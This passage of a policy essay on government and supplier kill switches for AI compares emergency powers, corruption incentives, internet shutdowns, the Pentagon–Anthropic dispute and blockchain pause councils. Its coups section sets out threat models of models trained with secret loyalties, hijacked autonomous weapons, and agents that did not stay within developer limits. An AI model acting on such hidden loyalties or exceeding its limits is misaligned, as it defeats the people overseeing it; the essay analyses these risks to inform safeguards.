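The Council of State ruled that house arrest cases were normally urgent, which entitled people to a judge's decision within about 48 hours. But it also let the government rely on unsigned notes from the intelligence services. Even with a quick hearing, people could contest little if they did not know who had accused them or on what evidence.

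France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande announced that it would end that month, but an attack in Nice that evening killed 86 people, and parliament extended it for another six months. Few politicians want to end an emergency if they could be blamed for an attack that follows.

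France's emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a new law had already moved milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. For example, officials could restrict suspects to their home town instead of their home, and needed a judge's approval before a search. Supporters argued that the country could not safely end the emergency without these powers. Parliament set the most intrusive ones to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. The repeated votes ended the emergency, but the expiry date failed to end the powers that replaced it. The new search rule also shows that an emergency power can gain a safeguard as it becomes permanent.

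### Canada's nine-day emergency

Canada used its Emergencies Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, more than three decades after Parliament passed it. Truck drivers and others protesting against COVID-19 rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government banned certain gatherings and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in them. Banks froze about 280 accounts. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it on 23 February, before the Senate had voted.

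The mandatory inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, although the judge who led it did not find the facts overwhelming. But a trial judge ruled against the government in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld that ruling. The appeal court found that the government had lacked reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency or a threat to national security as the act defines them, or that existing laws could not deal with the protests. It also found that the ban on gatherings violated freedom of expression, and that the order to the banks violated the right against unreasonable searches because it made them disclose people's property without a warrant or a specific procedure.

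Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by a lawyer who assisted one of the government's opponents, explains how the judges reached this result while deferring to the cabinet on policy. The act requires a threat of serious violence, but the government mostly cited economic damage. The police had cleared most of the blockades under ordinary law. The intelligence service had advised that there was no national security threat in the legal sense. A senior official asked for a second assessment, and the final memo to the prime minister said it was coming, but nobody wrote it.

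The inquiry revealed that gap, and the court let the challengers use the inquiry's evidence. The government had argued that the judges should consider only the few documents formally placed before the Governor General, who signs the cabinet's orders. Under that limit, the judges would not have seen most of what ministers knew, so the court needed the inquiry's evidence to be an effective safeguard.

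The government told the Supreme Court of Canada that the lower courts had judged it with hindsight and that their reasoning "neuters" the act, according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The hindsight objection has some force, since ministers had to act before they could know which blockades would end peacefully. But the Court of Appeal asked whether the cabinet had enough evidence at the time, and the missing assessment was not available then either. The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear the case. Its docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), lists filing deadlines up to May 2027, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

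### What the statistics show

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, so if four in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, seven would do so under an emergency.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) that the wording of a constitution helps to predict how readily governments declare emergencies. Their *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) compared natural disasters of similar severity and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, especially where emergencies were easier to declare. This surprised Bjørnskov and Voigt,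 who thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

None of these studies can show that emergency powers caused the damage. A civil conflict may both weaken democracy and lead a government to declare an emergency. A leader who already plans to silence opponents may declare one as a first step, in which case a stricter law might only change the method. Experts who rate a country's democracy may mark it down because of the emergency itself. The disaster study has a similar problem, because countries with poor public services may tend to give their leaders strong powers. Researchers can adjust for conditions they have measured, such as income, but nobody assigns constitutions or emergencies at random.

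The studies are evidence against the assumption that giving the executive more power reliably makes a country safer. They provide little evidence about a narrow power to stop software, which neither team studied.

### Where the precedent applies to a kill switch

An official deciding whether to stop an AI system would face much the same time pressure as a minister in a crisis, and the evidence may be just as secret. Judges are likely to defer to officials on both national security and unfamiliar technology. The Canadian ruling suggests that judges defer less when a statute sets conditions they can test, such as a threat of serious violence.

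Stops and the conditions for lifting them can also become permanent. A company whose system is off will accept almost any condition to turn it back on, and a temporary condition can become a standard requirement for the whole industry, much as French emergency powers passed into ordinary law. Stops could also be renewed repeatedly, as American emergencies have been, because an official who lifts a stop is blamed for any later accident, while the harm from keeping it falls on others.

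The comparison is weaker in other respects. Most emergency powers let the state do more, such as search homes or detain people, which takes many officials. A stop makes somebody else do less, so fewer people are needed to carry it out and fewer can refuse. But emergency law already contains some stops, such as Canada's order to the banks. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) introduced another, which prohibits transactions in electrical equipment that pose a security or operational risk.

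A stop order may also affect only one company. Millions of people were affected by the French emergency or paid more because of the tariffs, and they could complain to their representatives. A single developer has fewer allies, and its competitors may benefit from its closure. But a company with a large legal budget can go to court immediately, which many people under house arrest in France could not easily do.

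The greatest difference is speed. A network operator can cut off a system in minutes, and customers may move to a competitor within days. A court cannot order customers to return the way it can order the government to refund a tariff. Review can sometimes be much faster than it was in Canada. In December 2025, the US government halted construction of five offshore wind farms, citing national security and relying on its powers over the leases rather than a declared emergency. The first injunction came after three weeks, and Diamond reports that five courts blocked the halt. Even three weeks could be too long for a small AI company. The French hearings were faster still, but the unsigned notes gave judges little to examine. A short deadline for review therefore needs an equally short deadline for handing over the evidence.

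### When stopping a system enlarges the executive

A stop only switches something off, but whether that makes it a smaller power than an emergency decree depends on what the system was doing and who takes over its work.

| System that stops | What happens to its work | Effect on the executive |
|---|---|---|
| A company's faulty drawing program | Customers use another product | Little direct gain |
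| A program that wrongly cuts off benefits | Each claimant's last confirmed payment continues | Officials lose a means of cutting payments |
| The city's permit program | The mayor's staff decide each application | Officials gain discretion over every builder |
| A program that flags suspicious government spending | Nobody checks the spending | Officials escape a check on themselves |

In the last two cases, a stop has the same effect as an emergency decree that suspends a law, because it removes a rule that bound officials. Germany's removal of the Prussian government in 1932 was similar, in that Papen's order stopped one institution and its work passed to people he had chosen.

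The city can limit this gain without taking away the mayor's switch. While the permit program is off, applications could go to an independent board or to officials from a neighbouring city, who would apply the same building code.

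## How a switch gives its holder power

The mayor could profit from her power to turn the program off even if an independent board decided permit applications fairly while it was off. The company that runs the program for the city loses money during every suspension, so it may pay her not to order one, and she may never need to suspend the program to get that money.

### The price of a threat

In *Controlling Corruption* (1988), the economist Robert Klitgaard summarised the conditions in which officials become corrupt:

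corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability.

Nobody can measure these terms precisely, but a designer can use the formula to decide what to check. The mayor has a monopoly if nobody else can stop or restart the program. She has discretion if the charter lets her decide what counts as an emergency, and little accountability if she never has to give reasons.

Suppose an outage would cost the operator of an AI system $5 million, and an official offers to leave the system running in return for a payment. This corrupt offer carries a 10% chance of a $2 million penalty, an expected cost to the official of $200,000. The operator will pay up to $5 million and the official will accept anything above $200,000, which leaves $4.8 million to bargain over. If they split it equally, the operator pays $2.6 million.

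Better detection reduces that sum but can't eliminate it while the penalty is $2 million. Requiring co-signers reduces it more. In the last three rows of the table, every co-signer has to join the scheme, each has a separate 10% chance of exposing it, and all of them pay the penalty if it is exposed.

| Who must agree to a stop | Chance of exposure | Expected penalties | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
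| One official | 10% | $0.2 million | $4.8 million |
| One official, better detection | 50% | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| One official, certain detection | 100% | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Three co-signers | 27% | $1.6 million | $3.4 million |
| Five co-signers | 41% | $4.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Six co-signers | 47% | $5.6 million | Nothing |

One honest co-signer helps more than the table suggests, because the others can't carry out their threat without that signature. Confiscating the bribe also helps. If bribes are confiscated and the chance of detection is above about 71%, the most an operator would be willing to pay is too little to tempt a single official.

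If several officials could each order a stop on their own, extortion would get worse. In *Corruption* (1993), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained that when a business needs permission from several independent officials, each demands a bribe without regard to the others, and the total bribe rises. Adding a second official weakens the first one's monopoly only if the second can undo the first one's stop.

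A fallback system may be the cheapest protection. If moving customers to it cuts the cost of an outage to $150,000, the operator will not pay the $200,000 that the official needs.

When an official's threat to stop a system succeeds, the system keeps running, so an outsider would see only indirect signs of the threat. For example, the operator might hire a consultant close to the official or suddenly drop a lawsuit against the city. A city is more likely to notice such threats if it makes officials log every conversation with an operator about a possible stop and gives operators somewhere to report threats.

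### Payment for not stopping

An operator may also pay to avoid a justified stop. Suppose its faulty system will cost other people $30 million. The operator still loses $5 million if an official suspends the system, so it can offer the same bribe as before. Both sides gain from keeping this bribe quiet, whereas a victim of extortion has some reason to complain.

Co-signers make this kind of corruption easier. If six officials must all sign, the operator needs only one of them to refuse, and it can approach whichever is cheapest. (The section "Dividing the switch among several holders" covers rules that balance the two risks.)

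An outsider would see that alarms went off and the official didn't order a shutdown, which could also mean that the official was cautious or overworked. A reviewer would have to compare the alarms that officials ignored with those they acted on, and check whether the ignored ones came disproportionately from operators who had something to offer the officials.

### Stopping rivals and critics

When the holder of a kill switch stops a rival's or a critic's system, outsiders can see the order, and the reasons for it may be sound. To find evidence of bias, they have to look at the similar systems that the holder left running.

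Suppose the same alarm sounds at ten companies, four of which have criticised the minister. The minister suspends three systems, all belonging to critics. If the minister had chosen at random, the chance of this result would have been 4 in 120, or about 3%. The minister should have to explain the choice, although it does not prove retaliation, because the critics may run larger or riskier systems. A reviewer needs a list of every system that raised the alarm to make this comparison.

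Comparison is harder when the system is the only one of its kind, such as a program that checks the holder's own spending. The main clue for an outsider is then the timing of a suspension. For example, a suspension said to be for maintenance or security might begin shortly before a large payment and end soon after it.

### What governments do with an internet switch

Governments have used one powerful switch, the internet shutdown, for years. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024. They compiled the figures for Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and its partners, and the 2025 total was the highest since Access Now began counting in 2016.

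Of the shutdowns, 125 happened during armed conflict, 64 during protests and political instability, 12 during elections and 11 during school exams. Governments justify the exam shutdowns as a way to prevent cheating. Most of the protest shutdowns accompanied protests against the government or by opposition parties. Governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns, and when they gave a reason, they cited national security or public safety.

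Anti-government protests began in Togo on 26 June 2025. The authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and other services, and from 1 July to 5 September they slowed the internet to near uselessness every day from 9 a.m. to midnight. A user with no other information could have mistaken the slowdown for a bad connection.

A shutdown can also remove a check on the government, because people use the internet to document what officials do. Rosson and Anthonio found that 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 coincided with grave abuses such as murder or torture. During a five-day national blackout in Tanzania, residents filmed a deadly crackdown on protesters but could send the recordings abroad only in small batches. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar, an aid worker said people take shelter when the phone signal drops because they expect an air strike.

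Even a shutdown with a legitimate purpose can become routine. Iraq shut down the internet nationwide 36 times during exam periods between May and September 2025, which harmed millions of people who were not taking an exam.

India's law requires the authorities to publish internet shutdown orders, yet India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, more than any other country except Myanmar. This suggests that publicity alone is not a reliable check. A government may be embarrassed if it has to publish an override of the central bank, but it may lose little support among voters elsewhere when it publishes an order to cut off one district.

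The totals depend on what researchers count. Access Now, which campaigns against all shutdowns, includes blocks on single platforms and wartime attacks on telecommunications equipment, which do not require an official with a switch. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* recorded only 916 shutdowns in 61 countries over seven years, or about 131 a year. About 71% of them lasted a day or less, which is enough time to disrupt a protest or an election before most courts can intervene.

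Both counts show that governments often use such a switch. Neither can measure extortion, because when a threat succeeds, there is no shutdown to count. Stopping an AI system would also usually affect fewer people than an internet shutdown, so fewer would notice.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can hold switches too. In 2026, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might withhold its AI model Claude from military operations, and used its own power over contractors to exclude the company.

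American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he put this demand to Anthropic.

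On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a risk. Anthropic then told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

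This resembles the bargain with the corrupt official in that the threat of a large loss gave the government leverage. But Hegseth wanted a contract term for the state, and nobody has accused him of seeking money for himself. Anthropic also publicly refused before the deadline, so outsiders could see more than they would in most cases of pressure.

The Pentagon mainly argued that Anthropic held a switch of its own. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out in a memo that the company could alter the model's weights and safeguards. He also doubted that the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

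Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see how the Pentagon used it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after calling the company a danger. Comparisons like these can reveal when a system is being stopped selectively.

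On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. It relied on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude suppliers who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority said the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the Pentagon did not have to show bad intent. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term, not for its views.

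The appeals court accepted that a company can hold a kind of switch without a back door. A supplier that cannot turn off a model already in use can still decide what its replacement will refuse to do. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon will need new versions. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI would be "totally different" within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

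Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive acts such as sabotage, but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer objects to a supplier embedding itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a potential means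 of coercing suppliers.

The Pentagon has good reason not to depend on a company that may refuse a mission, and Judge Lin agreed that it can choose another supplier. But the reasoning in the appeals ruling could apply to any developer, because every developer trains its next model and can change what that model will do. In Klitgaard's terms, the ruling gives the defence secretary more discretion while weakening a court's ability to examine his motives. It also treats a company that states its limits in advance much like one that might secretly disable its product, although only the first gives the Pentagon time to find an alternative.

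On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Europe's dependence on American services

Foreign customers of American AI companies depend on both the supplier and the US government. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models, and the company disabled them for everyone (discussed in the section "Judging a stop order: the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026"). The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe called this a clear case of a kill switch. Bruno Retailleau, another French politician, warned that others could unplug a dependent nation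 overnight.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disputes that the order targeted Europe. Americans lost the models too, and officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to voluntarily withdraw them from all users. He thinks the order singled out foreigners because export control, which depends on nationality, was the strongest legal tool immediately available. But he accepts that one government's decision was enough to take the models away from everyone.

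Europe's worry does not depend on the motive in that case. As Pettit's theory of domination implies, a hospital that relies on an American model is exposed even if the US government never intends to harm it. The hospital also could not easily tell a political order from a technical fault or a company's excessive caution, because the service stops in all three cases.

It can be hard to establish whether a provider has cut off a service. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court.

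Christakis warns that giving up the American models now would leave European banks and hospitals less able to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. These institutions could use those models while keeping a tested alternative ready. The alternative could be worse than the American models, as long as it made a threat of disconnection much less damaging.

### AI-enabled coups

The most extreme danger is that somebody uses control over AI to take over a state. Like O'Keefe and colleagues, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

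They identify three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at a developer might train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

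A kill switch can give its holder exclusive access if they stop everyone else's systems and keep one running. Hacking could have a similar effect. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* describes a scenario in which plotters disable some of a country's autonomous weapons and take over others during a constitutional crisis. They would then need few forces of their own.

A switch could also defeat a coup if someone outside the plot held it. A legislature with a switch could disable the military AI systems that the plotters were using in place of soldiers. But if it used the switch by mistake during a war, the country might be unable to defend itself.

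Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, audit them for secret loyalties and protect them against theft. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. They also recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that the people responsible for checking the executive are not left with weaker tools.

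One objection is that such a takeover would give plenty of warning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt new technology slowly, even when its abilities improve fast. On that view, armies would replace their soldiers over many years, giving legislatures time to respond. This objection is stronger against the AI army scenario than against the hacking scenario, which would require only the attacker, not the whole military, to adopt AI.

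Another objection is that the AI might not obey. A leader who replaces soldiers with AI has to trust the AI to follow orders, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not reliably stay within their developer's limits. Unreliable systems might cause a coup to fail, but they could also do great damage in the process.

The proposed remedies also conflict with other safety measures. Sharing a powerful model more widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it lets more people misuse the model and makes the model harder to stop. Developers already face this choice. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5 only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because of its hacking ability. This kept the model from many criminals but gave a few organisations an advantage.

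No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the argument depends on how capable and obedient future systems will be. Buying from several suppliers is worthwhile even if the risk of a coup is small, because it also protects the government if a supplier refuses or fails to provide its system. Giving one official a switch over all the suppliers' systems would remove part of that protection.

### Whether a switch is also a weakness

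A thief who steals the password or signing key for the switch gains the same power as a lawful holder, without having to answer to anyone. An outsider might see just an unexplained outage, or a valid order that the official named on it denies giving.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory switch would be a deliberate vulnerability in systems that banks, power grids and water companies may come to rely on. It compares the Act to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them. The government announced the chip in 1993, and a researcher found a serious flaw the next year.

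Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that users of the Clipper chip could forge the data field that was supposed to give the government access. The chip checked the field with a number only 16 bits long, so a forger needed about 65,000 attempts on average to find a fake that it would accept. Users could then keep the encryption and lock the government out. For a kill switch, the equivalent would be closer to a criminal disabling the switch than taking it over.

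*The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, describes a better precedent for a takeover. Intruders secretly activated functions built into Vodafone's telephone exchanges in Greece so that the authorities could carry out lawful wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005, the intruders used these functions to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

The chipmaker Nvidia takes the same position as CyberScoop. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches, and that building them in would help hackers and hostile states. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. The lost foreign sales that Castro describes also give Nvidia a commercial reason to object.

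How much security risk a kill switch adds depends on where it acts. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off, and so could an attacker who gained administrator control of those servers. Requiring the developer to keep and test that ability therefore adds little new risk. But a chip's maker normally has no way to turn it off once it is in a customer's data centre. Adding a remote switch would give attackers a new target, and one flaw could affect every chip of the same design.

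CyberScoop also acknowledges that a kill switch threatens the availability of a service, whereas the Clipper chip threatened the confidentiality of messages. Someone who stole a switch could leave a hospital unable to treat patients, even though the switch would not by itself reveal the hospital's records.

Designers can choose what a thief could do with a stolen signing key. If a chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop, the thief can halt every chip the order reaches. If the chip stops only when its licence expires, the thief can renew licences that should lapse but cannot cut off anyone immediately. The thief would have to block renewals and wait, which gives the owners time to respond. Expiring licences therefore protect better against sabotage, but they take longer than a stop order to shut down a dangerous system.

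Hosted models present a similar choice. The government could halt a developer's servers directly, or it could send an order to staff, who would confirm it by calling back on a known number. The call makes a forged order less likely to succeed, and staff can refuse an order that is plainly unlawful, but calling back takes time. For systems that can fail as quickly as Knight Capital's did, an automatic limit inside the company is safer than a switch held by the government, because it leaves no switch outside the company for someone to steal.

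## Dividing the switch among several holders

Threshold authorisation makes a switch harder to steal or to use alone by requiring at least *k* of *n* holders to agree to a stop. If three must agree, a thief has to steal three people's keys instead of a single password, and a mayor has to persuade two colleagues to sign before she can stop anything. The same requirement makes a justified stop slower and easier to block.

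The older model is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. This prevents a lone officer from launching without orders, but it does not divide the decision to launch, because the president alone can order it and the officers only check that the order is genuine. Delay does little harm in peacetime, since the missile simply stays in its silo. But if a kill switch needs two people and one is asleep, the faulty system keeps running.

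### Counting the votes

Take five independent holders. Each is 90% likely to vote for a stop when the facts justify one, and 10% likely to vote for one when they do not. If a stop needs three votes, the chance of a wrongful stop is the chance that three, four or five holders make the same mistake:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The same method gives the other figures.

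| Votes needed | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of a missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single holder would make each error 10% of the time. Requiring three votes out of five cuts both error rates to below 1%, because it pools five judgements. Three is not always the best number. If the system has a good safe state, so that stopping does little harm, a city might require only two votes and accept more wrongful stops in exchange for almost never missing a justified one.

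The threshold also determines how many holders someone would have to corrupt. If a stop requires *k* of *n* holders, it takes *k* corrupt holders to order a wrongful stop and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a justified one. With a threshold of three out of five, both numbers are three.

### When the holders are not independent

These figures hold only if the holders err independently. If three of the five holders work for the same company and vote as their boss wishes, they decide every vote. Both error rates then rise from 0.9% to 10%, the same as if the city had one holder. Even two holders who always vote together raise both error rates to 2.8%.

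Holders with different employers may still rely on the same information. Suppose all five watch one monitor, and in 5% of the cases where no stop is justified, it shows a fault so convincing that each holder is 90% likely to vote for a stop. The chance of a wrongful stop under the three-vote rule rises to about 6%. Requiring all five votes reduces it only to 3%, compared with 0.001% if the holders were independent. Adding a second monitor would help more than requiring more votes.

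Fear can also sway all the holders in the same direction. If the operator threatens to sue anyone who votes for a stop, and each holder's chance of supporting a justified stop drops from 90% to 60%, the three-vote rule will miss 32% of justified stops. Shortly after a disaster elsewhere, the holders may be more afraid of doing nothing. If each becomes 30% likely to join a wrongful stop, the group will order one 16% of the time. Legal protection for holders who act in good faith addresses the fear of being sued but not the fear of doing nothing.

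### Splitting the power by task or by time

A city could let the mayor propose a stop and require an independent board to confirm it, rather than give five people equal votes. If the mayor and the board are each right 90% of the time and judge independently, only 1% of wrongful stops get through, but 19% of justified ones fail. The city could block fewer justified stops by letting the mayor's order take effect at once and lapse after a day unless the board confirms it. The mayor would then fail to start 10% of justified stops, and 1% of wrongful ones would last beyond the first day. However, the board would still end some justified stops too early.

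Another arrangement lets any holder pause the system for an hour and requires three of the five to extend the pause. With the earlier figures, a justified pause almost always starts, and it continues past the hour 99.1% of the time. When a pause is not justified, one still starts 41% of the time but lasts longer than an hour only 0.9% of the time. This works better than any single threshold when an hour's pause does little harm. The rules must also prevent one holder from stopping the system indefinitely by starting a new pause every hour.

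### MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

Blockchain organisations have tried most of these arrangements. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and it can run programs that move money automatically. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) governs such programs by votes, usually one per token. Many DAOs entrust emergencies to a multisig, an account that can make transactions only when enough of its members sign with their keys. Software enforces the threshold, and anyone can see when the account was used.

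MakerDAO, now called Sky, runs a digital currency called Dai that is meant to stay worth one dollar. It let a minority of its voters shut the system down against the majority's wishes. Holders of its voting token, MKR, could pay tokens into an emergency shutdown module, and once the total reached a threshold, anyone could start the shutdown. In the resulting safe state, users can claim the net value of the assets they are entitled to, according to MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)*. Holders lost the tokens they paid in whether or not the shutdown happened, according to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, which gives a critical bug and a malicious majority as the two reasons for using the module.

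The threshold had to be high enough to stop people from shutting the system down for profit. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a 2022 analysis, considers an attacker who borrows 110,000 MKR, sells them at $1,500 each, triggers the shutdown and buys them back at $75. The trade earns about $157 million, but at the threshold of 150,000 MKR, the attacker would have to destroy tokens worth $225 million and would lose $68 million overall. At the earlier threshold of 100,000, the attack would have made about $7 million, and at the original 50,000, about $82 million.

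A high threshold made the switch less useful in a real emergency. Ten of the largest individual wallets had to act together to trigger the module, and according to the analysis, a member who discovered a critical bug would do better to sell their tokens than to burn them. Members who began paying in also risked alerting the majority, which could disable the module before they reached the threshold. MakerDAO's *Emergency Shutdown Module* reports that by late 2023 the threshold was 500,000 MKR and members had paid in about a thousandth of one token.

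Sky (2025) proposed disabling the module by raising the threshold to infinity, and its documentation now lists the module as deprecated. The same proposal added Protego, a tool for cancelling approved changes before they take effect. Holders of a switch need a reason to use it, but MakerDAO charged those who used it while everyone else benefited for free.

### Pause guardians and their sunsets

A pause guardian is a person or group that can suspend parts of a program but does not govern it. At the lending service Compound, token holders choose the guardian, a community multisig that can pause deposits, withdrawals and several other operations. At Euler, another lending service, two outside security firms or the operations team can pause the program, but only the operations team can restart it, according to Euler's documentation.

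The powers of such groups can grow. Compound's members later also let their multisig cancel malicious proposals, subject to periodic renewal. The first term expired in February 2025, and nobody proposed a renewal for more than five weeks. Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) extended the power by about six months, and a second renewal added a year. In February 2026, seven months before that year ended, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended it to February 2030. Compound's renewals became longer over time, unlike Ackerman's, which become harder to win.

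Members sometimes refuse to renew a council. The Ethereum Name Service, which provides readable names for blockchain accounts, has a council whose only power is to cancel malicious proposals, which takes four of its eight members. Its first term ran until 24 July 2026. *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, a proposal by avsa.eth, would have renewed the council for two years and let only a vote of the whole DAO extend it again, but it failed.

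An expiry date on the power to stop a system can also prevent a necessary stop. In November 2025, thieves exploited a flaw in Balancer, an exchange program. Elem and Talmon report in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) that the team could pause the newer pools of money, but its power to pause some older ones had expired, so it could not protect them. They recommend that such a power expire only after specified security checks.

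### The councils of Arbitrum and Optimism

Arbitrum and Optimism run networks that process transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain and record the results on it. Each has an elected security council, but the two divide their councils' powers differently.

Arbitrum's council has 12 members, six of whom face election each year. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine members to sign an emergency action, which can change any of the network's software without delay. A comparable change by public vote normally takes at least 42 days. Routine changes by the council also need nine signatures but go through a waiting period. The council may use its emergency power only in a "true security emergency", though the software can only count signatures and cannot check whether there is an emergency. The council must publish a full report afterwards.

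Four refusals can block a stop that needs nine votes out of 12, so the constitution recommends that no more than three members come from one organisation or group. If the members judged independently and were each 90% reliable, they would miss 2.6% of justified stops and order a wrongful one about once in six million cases. The second figure is not believable for 12 people who work in the same small industry and may all read the same incident report. The recommended limit addresses only one way their mistakes can coincide.

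Optimism's council has 13 voting members, and 75% of them must sign, which means ten, according to Optimism's *Governance, Sequencer & Enterprise Facts (2026)*. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* requires both the council and the Optimism Foundation to approve software upgrades. It also allows the council to appoint a deputy who can pause withdrawals but cannot lift the pause, and to dismiss the deputy at any time.

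Optimism had a deputy because the council "cannot be expected to react quickly in an emergency situation", according to its *Security Council Safe*. Under an older runbook from OP Labs, the company that develops the software, authorised staff at OP Labs and at the exchange company Coinbase could each pause withdrawals across all the connected networks without a second approval.

A pause now expires after about three months unless the council extends it, and nobody can repeat it until the council resets the mechanism. But a deputy could pause one network and then, just before that pause expired, pause all of them, which would keep the first network's withdrawals closed for six months. According to Optimism's documentation, the council cannot limit a pause to particular users. This makes a pause a poor way to target a critic, but innocent users lose access too.

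### From the DAO reversal to the Sui freeze

The best-known reversal had no authorised holder. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's rules kept the money locked for several weeks, which gave everyone time to argue, as few later thefts did. In July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted new software that returned the money. A minority considered this a breach of the promise that nobody could rewrite the record, and kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic.

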